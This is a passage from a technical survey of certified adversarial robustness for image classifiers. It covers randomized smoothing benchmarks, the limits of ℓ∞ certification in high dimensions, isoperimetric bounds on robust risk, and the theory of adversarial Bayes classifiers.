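The noise is usually far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while typical certified radii are between 0.5 and 3. A network trained only on clean images usually fails under such noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 classified and certified 63.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius zero when the network had trained on noisy images, and 8.4% when it had not.

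Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Others place a denoiser in front of a classifier and treat the pair as the base classifier, which leaves the proof unchanged. Carlini and colleagues used a single step of a diffusion model as the denoiser. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's errors move images away from the classifier's training data. They therefore searched for noise that made the classifier fail after denoising and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

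Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replaced the pair with one network. It first learns to represent the same image similarly at neighbouring noise levels, and then learns the labels. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii:

| Method | Test images | Samples per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Time per image |
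|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 110 s |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller network | 500 | 10,000 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | – | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – | 101 s |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | – |

The times come from different graphics processors. Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes per image with 10,000 samples for the earlier diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues.

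The last row has the highest accuracies, but with only 100 test images, its 64% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. At radius 1.0, its lead over a fine-tuned version of Carlini's pipeline is five images.

On CIFAR-10 the two recent methods are closer, and each used 500 test images:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
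| Lei and colleagues | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Lei and colleagues' method took 16 seconds per image. Hedayatnia and colleagues also list the older method SmoothAdv at 74.9% for radius 0.25 and 63.4% for radius 0.5, so progress at small radii has been slight.

Each entry in these tables uses the noise level that suits its radius, but a deployed classifier usually has to use one level for all radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the effect of this restriction on CIFAR-10 with Carlini's pipeline. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 57.02% at radius 0.5 but zero at radius 1.0, which is above the sampling ceiling. At σ = 1.0, it was 32.17% at radius 0.5 and 19.34% at radius 1.0.

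Sun and colleagues use a second network to set σ for each input. The proof compares noise around x with noise around x+δ and fails if σ differs between the two, so they also smooth the second network and certify that its output stays constant around x. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the failure probabilities add. After fine-tuning, the same system reached certified accuracies of 45.27% at radius 0.5 and 17.84% at radius 1.25. Certification took 22.58 seconds per input, compared with 14.07 for standard smoothing.

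### Faster estimates with weaker guarantees

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* instead trains a network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates the predictions so that the radii hold with high probability. This calibration controls how often the radii are wrong across inputs similar to the calibration data, whereas fresh sampling gives a guarantee for each input.

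Lin and colleagues avoid the noisy runs by approximating the network as linear around x and sampling from a simple probability distribution fitted to that approximation. They report 75.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, in 0.7 seconds per image. Their radii are not comparable with those above because the confidence bound accounts for sampling from the fitted distribution but not for the error of the linear approximation.

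Their comparison shows that this error can be large. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires the base classifier to be right on at least 97.7% of noisy copies. Direct sampling of a network trained without noise certified no image at that radius. If both methods used the same network, as the set-up suggests, the fitted distribution greatly overstates the network's accuracy on noisy copies.

### What the certificate covers

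The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier. Running the base classifier once on the clean image gives no guarantee, since the base classifier may have adversarial perturbations with norm well below R.

The program that classifies noisy copies and counts the votes also differs from the ideal smoothed classifier, because it can abstain. For prediction, Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 noisy copies, which took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. The program abstained when the vote was too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by moving the input to a point where the top two labels are almost equally likely. The certificate doesn't rule out this attack, because it only covers changes in the ideal classifier's label.

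The radius can also be pessimistic, because W is rarely a half-space. Suppose the base classifier gives a random wrong label 1% of the time on every input. Then p is 0.99 everywhere and no perturbation of any size changes the smoothed label, but the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is only 1.163.

In the two-unit ReLU network, W bends around the unperturbed input. At σ = 0.5, p is 0.788, the certified radius is 0.40, and the smoothed classifier's true safe radius is about 0.42. Both radii are below the base network's safe radius of 0.5, so smoothing makes this classifier less robust.

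### ℓ∞ balls in high dimensions

To certify an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions, Gaussian smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius larger than ε√d, the ℓ2 distance from the centre to a corner.

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the ℓ2 distance from the center of the ℓ∞ ball to a corner is 0.43. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 62.8% at ℓ2 radius 0.5 therefore also holds for this ℓ∞ ball, and it is close to the best deterministic result above, 66.04%. At ε = 8/255 the distance is 1.74. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system certified only 8.83% of images at ℓ2 radius 1.75, while SortNet certified 40.39% at ε = 8/255 with a deterministic proof. For an ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255, less than one brightness level.

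Changing the noise distribution does not seem to solve this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, 2020) proved that for a large class of distributions with independent noise in each coordinate, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. They also found that within a family of distributions that generalizes the Gaussian, the Gaussian is the best choice up to a constant factor.

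Larger images may tolerate more noise, however. If an image has twice the resolution in each direction, averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding the image's content. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius can stay the same. Cohen and colleagues use this argument to explain why ℓ2 radii can grow with resolution.

Wu and colleagues proved in 2021 that ℓ2 radii are at most 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. Gaussian noise has length about σ√d, so this limit is about 5σ in any dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) relies on the limit to claim that ℓ2 radii shrink with dimension too, but the limit doesn't show this when σ is fixed.

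### Using more information about the base classifier

Since R is the largest radius that p can justify, certifying a larger one requires more facts about the base classifier. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method, which certifies a perturbation only if it is safe for every base classifier that matches the measured facts. Each added fact excludes some of these classifiers, so the certified region can grow but not shrink.

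The certificate can also use the gradient of the smoothed probability, which measures how quickly p changes as x moves. A half-space gives the steepest gradient possible for a given p. If the measured gradient is less steep, W can't be a half-space, and the worst remaining W for the ℓ2 radius has two parts, on opposite sides of x.

The gain is largest when the gradient is zero, which gives the two parts equal mass. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, each part has mass 0.005 and begins at distance 1.288 from x. The certified radius therefore rises from 1.163 to about 1.288, an increase of 11%. At p = 0.6 the radius rises from 0.127 to about 0.34, but inputs with such low p have the smallest radii to begin with.

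Mohapatra and colleagues found only marginal gains in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gains were larger for the ℓ1 norm and for perturbations of a single colour channel, because the new region extends further in some directions than in others. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also reports modest improvements from using the gradient. It calls this a meaningful negative result because its bounds are tight, so no better proof is possible from the same information.

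Measuring the gradient also takes many samples. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that measuring the whole vector accurately enough to be useful would take 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which they could estimate from 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ certificate needs the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the number of samples for that still grows with d. In practice, they usually get the ℓ∞ radius by dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d instead.

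They also prove that the smoothed probability and all its derivatives at x determine the smoothed classifier everywhere. A certifier that knew all these values could find the exact safe region wherever the top label has probability above one half, so the limits proved by Kumar and colleagues would no longer apply. No known method can estimate enough derivatives to do this.

Other methods add different facts. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also measures how often the base classifier is right under a second noise distribution, so W's mass must match the measurements under both. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant that holds for the base network near x, which rules out an abrupt jump from one label to the other at the edge of a half-space. The larger radius is a valid certificate only if the constant is a proven upper bound,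 and proving one for a large network brings back the difficulty that smoothing was meant to avoid.

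## Adversarial sets across a whole data distribution

A certificate covers one input at a time. Robust risk measures how often an attacker could succeed across the data distribution. It is the probability that an input drawn from that distribution has a non-empty adversarial set, and it depends on how close ordinary inputs lie to the region where the classifier is wrong. In high dimensions, even a tiny error region can be close to almost every input.

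### Enlarging the error region

Under the error-region definition, an input has a non-empty adversarial set exactly when it lies within ε of a point of the error region E. These inputs form the enlarged region

E_ε = {e + δ : e in E, δ in B},

which mathematicians call the Minkowski sum of E and B. The ordinary error rate is the probability of E, and the robust risk is the probability of E_ε.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the true label changes at 5 but the classifier switches at 6, so E is the interval from 5 to 6. At ε = 1, the enlarged region runs from 4 to 7. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 10, the error rate is 10% and the robust risk is 30%.

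If we know the robust risk at every radius, we also know how far typical inputs are from an error. For example, the median distance to E is the radius at which robust risk reaches one half.

The corrupted-instance definition needs a separate enlarged region for each class. An input of class c has a non-empty adversarial set when it lies within ε of the region where the classifier outputs a label other than c.

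### The shape that grows least

For a given error rate, the robust risk depends on the shape of E, and an isoperimetric inequality gives the lowest possible risk. By the classical inequality, a ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume. The version needed here identifies which region of a given probability gains the least probability when enlarged.

For standard Gaussian data, where every coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, that region is a half-space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, credit this result to Sudakov and Tsirelson. If E has probability Φ(a), then in the ℓ2 norm

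probability of E_ε ≥ Φ(a + ε).

An error rate of 1% gives a = −2.326. The best arrangement puts all the errors where the first coordinate is above 2.326. Enlarging this region by ε moves its flat boundary to 2.326 − ε, so the lowest possible robust risk is Φ(ε − 2.326):

| ℓ2 radius ε | Lowest possible robust risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 37.2% |
| 2.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4.65 | 99% |

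These values hold in any dimension, but the norm of a typical Gaussian input grows with the dimension, from about 55 in 3,072 dimensions to about 388 in 150,528. The radius at which half of all inputs become vulnerable is therefore at most about 4% of a typical input's norm in 3,072 dimensions and 0.6% in 150,528.

Other error regions are closer to typical inputs. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every input with norm above 57.1, which again has probability 1% in 3,072 dimensions. Norms vary so little around 55.4 that half of all inputs lie within 1.65 of this region.

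The possible distance grows only slowly as accuracy improves. Doubling it from 2.33 to 4.65 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. A classifier with no errors has an empty E, so its error-region robust risk is zero at every radius.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this relationship on data whose true labels are known everywhere. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions, and the classifier must tell which sphere each input lies on.

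They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and observed no errors. They next ran projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its original sphere after each step. All points on a sphere have the same true label, so if the network's label changes from the correct one during the search, the new label is an error.

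The attack found errors at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in lower dimensions, from 10 to 90, the attack found no errors.

They also proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on that sphere and n is the dimension. The error region that maximizes this distance is a spherical cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so this is the Gaussian result on a smaller scale.

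With 1% error in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Ten million draws produced no errors, so the error rate is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. At that rate the limit would be about 0.22, so the measured 0.18 is not far from the best a network this accurate could achieve.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to compare with this limit, using three architectures and training sets of different sizes. They measured the error rate and the average distance at several stages of training. The distances were always close to the theoretical best for the observed error rate, so these networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

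One of the architectures shows how a network can be almost perfectly accurate and still have errors near most inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although well over half of its coefficients were outside this range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker can instead move the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong.

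When trained on unlimited data, the same architecture learned a perfect solution, with no adversarial examples on the spheres. The theorem therefore relates robustness to the error rate on this dataset but doesn't make errors inevitable. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, because greater confidence on typical points can lower the average loss even if the network is no longer correct everywhere.

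### Strings of bits

Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar limit for uniformly random n-bit strings, where the radius is the number of bits an attacker may flip. The error region that grows least is a Hamming ball, the set of strings within a certain number of flips of one fixed string.

If the error region is a ball centred on the all-ones string, it contains the strings with the most 1s. The number of 1s has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so an error region with probability 1% starts about 2.326 × √n/2 ≈ 1.16√n above the mean. About 1.16√n flips therefore bring half of all strings into the region, and twice as many raise the robust risk to 99%. For reaching half of all strings, Diochnos and colleagues give 1.17√n as a limit that holds as n grows, and 1.52√n for every n.

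For a string of 10,000 bits, 1.17√n is 117 flips, or about 1.2% of the string. Diochnos and colleagues note that limits of this kind apply only to particular distributions, not to those that produce images or voices.

### Images in the unit cube

Shafahi and colleagues allow a much wider range of distributions. Their inputs are images with n values between 0 and 1, which lie in a cube, and they make two assumptions about a class c:

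- The probability density of images in the class never exceeds some finite number U.
- The classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube.

They then bound the probability that an image of class c is correctly classified and has no adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 norm up to ε. The proof converts the problem into the Gaussian one:

1. Apply Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector. The result is uniform over the cube.
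2. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this step divides every distance by at least √(2π), about 2.5.
3. Inputs with labels other than c fill at least half of the cube. By the Gaussian inequality, inputs within ε of them fill at least Φ(2.5ε).
4. The remaining inputs, which are safe, fill at most 1 − Φ(2.5ε). Since the density is at most U, an image of class c is safe with probability at most U(1 − Φ(2.5ε)).

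Shafahi and colleagues replace the last expression with the simpler U exp(−πε²)/(2πε), which is slightly larger. The printed theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, which is a misprint. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects it using the proof.

The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so it applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so U = 2. Then at ε = 1, about 99% of the images in a class are misclassified or vulnerable under any classifier that meets the second assumption. By comparison, opposite corners of a 3,072-dimensional cube are about 55 apart.

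The result is much weaker for ℓ∞ perturbations. If a classifier decides by whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5, an attacker with ε = 8/255 can change the label only when that pixel is within 8/255 of the threshold. Enlarging one half of the cube by this radius covers only 53% of the cube, however many other pixels there are. The theorem's ℓ∞ limit is also close to 53%, so a better proof under the same assumptions would not improve it much.

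### Whether images meet the assumptions

The crucial assumption is the limit on density. If a class fills a box that covers 90% of the range of every coordinate, its density is 0.9^(−n), which is about 10^141 for 3,072 coordinates. The theorem is then uninformative unless ε is at least about 10, far above the radii that verifiers certify on CIFAR-10.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how small a region real image classes occupy. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that a classifier must trace to one of ten generators. For each class, they rotated the coordinate axes to match the main directions of variation and measured the smallest box containing the images. They wrote its volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller share of the cube.

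The average λ was between 0.80 and 1.28 at 32×32 pixels, depending on the dataset, and between 2.27 and 2.91 at 96×96. The volume therefore shrinks at least exponentially with the number of pixels. The density limit U must be at least e^(λn), so the theorem is uninformative unless ε²/n exceeds about λ/π. Even for λ = 0.80, this requires changing a typical pixel value by half its full range, which is enough to turn any image grey.

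These estimates are rough. Constructing the box requires more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used at least 30,000 images per class, most of them rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals in the seed and food datasets. But the estimate of λ would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply to the small perturbations that attacks use.

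Earlier studies measured concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly, by estimating how much probability lies far from any set that contains half of the data. They used only low-resolution images and did not examine how concentration changes with resolution.

A small region does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues showing that low robust risk is possible only if at least one class is localized in a small volume. The known sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated, and no practical method can check this for real images.

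### Resolution and robustness

To test whether dimension itself causes vulnerability, Shafahi and colleagues consider a version of MNIST in which each pixel becomes a b×b block of identical pixels. The number of dimensions grows by a factor of b², but the best achievable robustness does not get worse. Averaging each block recovers the original image and divides the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation by at least b. A classifier robust at radius ε on MNIST therefore gives one robust at radius bε on the enlarged images.

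Ordinary trained networks were nevertheless easier to attack on the enlarged images. With adversarial training, the radius doubled whenever the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for 56×56 MNIST, although both have about 3,100 inputs. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

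Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started with high-resolution images and shrank them to four sizes. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four training or defence methods for each dataset and size. They then measured the perturbation needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, with the mean squared error of the perturbation converted to a typical change per colour value and an ℓ2 norm.

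| Dataset | Typical change, 64×64 | Typical change, 400×400 | ℓ2 norm, 64×64 | ℓ2 norm, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that attacks become easier at the larger size because attackers could succeed with a smaller change to each pixel. The ℓ2 norm of the total change still rose, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. It rose by factors between 1.3 and 2.6, less than the factor of 6.25 that the rule for enlarged MNIST would have required.

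The experiment shows how particular trained networks behave, so it doesn't establish what the best classifier could achieve. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks causes this behavior.

They also studied targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label. If that label covers a share V of the cube, their theorem adds about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the ℓ2 radius needed for an untargeted attack. For V = 0.1%, this is about 1.5 in any dimension. The theorem relies on the same density limit, so it doesn't apply to real images either. In the experiments, however, the extra distortion for a targeted attack shrank as resolution increased.

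### The dimension of a network's idea of a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study how widely a network applies its labels. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all images to which it assigns that label with probability above 0.9. The cat manifold contains photographs of cats, but also noise images that the network confidently labels "cat". Many images in it are therefore in the error region or have no sensible true label.

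They sampled each manifold by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λ values are now the variances along the samples' main directions. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. Across 18 networks with robust accuracy from 0% to over 70%, more robust networks had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread over so many dimensions must pass close to almost every image.

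They support this with a model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum. Even then, the distance is about 7, which is four times the largest ℓ2 perturbation that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. The model explains why distance falls with dimension, but not why such small attacks succeed.

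The sampling method may also explain part of the correlation. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction. If a network needs only a small change to become confident, the samples keep most of that variation and the ratio stays high. A robust network usually needs a larger change, which could lower the ratio even if dimension did not cause vulnerability.

### The best classifier under attack

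The Bayes classifier achieves the lowest possible ordinary error rate by choosing the most probable label at each input separately. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) study its counterpart for robust risk in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. This counterpart is harder to find because whether x is vulnerable depends on the labels throughout the ball around it.

With two labels, let T be the region that the classifier labels positive. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the robust risk is the sum of two probabilities:

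- the probability that an input is negative and lies within ε of T;
- the probability that an input is positive and lies within ε of the complement of T.

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a choice of T that minimizes this sum.

The adversarial Bayes classifier, which minimizes robust risk, can differ from the Bayes classifier even when the labels have no noise. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 10 and are positive only from 4 to 5. The Bayes classifier labels that interval positive and makes no errors. But at ε = 0.4, an attacker can succeed on negative inputs within 0.4 of the interval and on positive inputs within 0.4 of either end, so its robust risk is 16%. Labelling everything negative raises the ordinary error rate to 10% but lowers the robust risk to 10%, the lowest possible value here.

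Awasthi and colleagues prove that an adversarial Bayes classifier exists under general conditions. They also show that if T is the set a classifier labels positive, removing any points of T that lie in no ball of radius ε contained in T does not increase the robust risk. In one dimension, an isolated positive interval shorter than 2ε can therefore be relabeled negative without increasing that risk.

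*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, for small ε, the distance between the two classifiers within a bounded region is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the more probable label changes at a definite rate across the boundary. The constants typically grow only polynomially with the dimension d.

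These limits apply when the data distribution is known exactly. Morris and colleagues need at least about ε^(−Cd) examples to obtain similar limits from a finite sample, where d is the number of inputs and C lies between 1.5 and 3. At ε = 0.1, that is between a thousand and a million examples for two inputs, and more than 10^4,600 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Open and closed balls

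Robust risk is the probability of an enlarged region, but probability is defined only for measurable sets. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the sum of two measurable sets may not be measurable, so the robust risk of an unusual classifier might be undefined.

The measurability problem comes from using closed balls, which include perturbations of norm exactly ε. Awasthi and colleagues solve it by working with universally measurable sets, a larger collection than the usual one. They prove that enlarging a universally measurable set by a closed ball gives another such set. The extended version of their paper corrects a measurability claim in the original.

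Morris and colleagues use open balls, which exclude perturbations of norm exactly ε. The enlarged region is then a union of open balls, so it is open and therefore measurable, whatever the shape of the original region.

The choice between open and closed balls doesn't affect robust risk when the data have a probability density, because the inputs exactly ε from a given region have probability zero. It can matter for a single input. In the linear example with ℓ∞ safe radius 1/3, the closed ball of that radius contains one adversarial perturbation, at a corner, and the open ball contains none. Closed balls suit digital images, where a change of exactly 8/255 can easily occur. They also avoid measurability problems for a network with continuous scores if ties count as errors, because the inputs with margin zero or less form a closed set, and enlarging that set by a closed ball gives another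 closed set.

### Robust risk as the radius grows

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) studies how robust risk grows with the radius. For each input x, φ(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves x to the decision boundary. The data lie on the data manifold, a smooth m-dimensional surface in the input space.

If an input x is correctly classified and the true label is constant nearby, φ(x) is its maximum safe radius. An attacker can move x to the boundary within radius ε exactly when φ(x) ≤ ε, so the inputs that can be moved this way form a sublevel set of φ. The level set φ(x) = ε contains only the inputs that become vulnerable at exactly that radius.

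If the radius increases from ε to ε + t, the newly vulnerable inputs form a thin shell next to the level set. Huang proves that, for small t, the probability of each part of the shell grows in proportion to t^γ, where

γ = (m − k)/β.

Here k is the number of directions along the data manifold in which φ does not change to first order, and β describes how quickly φ rises in the others, with β = 1 if the rise is proportional to distance. In the simplest case, φ changes steadily in one direction and is flat in the rest, so γ = 1 and doubling the increase in radius, t, doubles the newly vulnerable share. If φ rises in two directions from a smaller set, γ = 2 and doubling t quadruples that share.

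The Gaussian example with 1% error behaves like the simplest case. Raising the radius from 1 to 1.1 makes another 1.8% of inputs vulnerable, and raising it from 1 to 1.2 adds about 3.8%. In this example, Huang's vulnerable share differs slightly from the error-region robust risk. At radius zero, the robust risk is already 1%, but Huang's share is zero because almost no input lies exactly on the decision boundary. Huang's share also leaves out inputs that are too deep inside the error region to reach the boundary.

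The isoperimetric inequalities bound robust risk using only the error rate, whereas Huang's law relates the growth of robust risk to the shape of a particular classifier's boundary near the data. Applying the law to a trained network would require estimates of φ and of the data manifold's dimension, and evidence that the network meets the theory's regularity conditions. Huang also distinguishes whether a short path to the boundary exists from whether an attack can find it.
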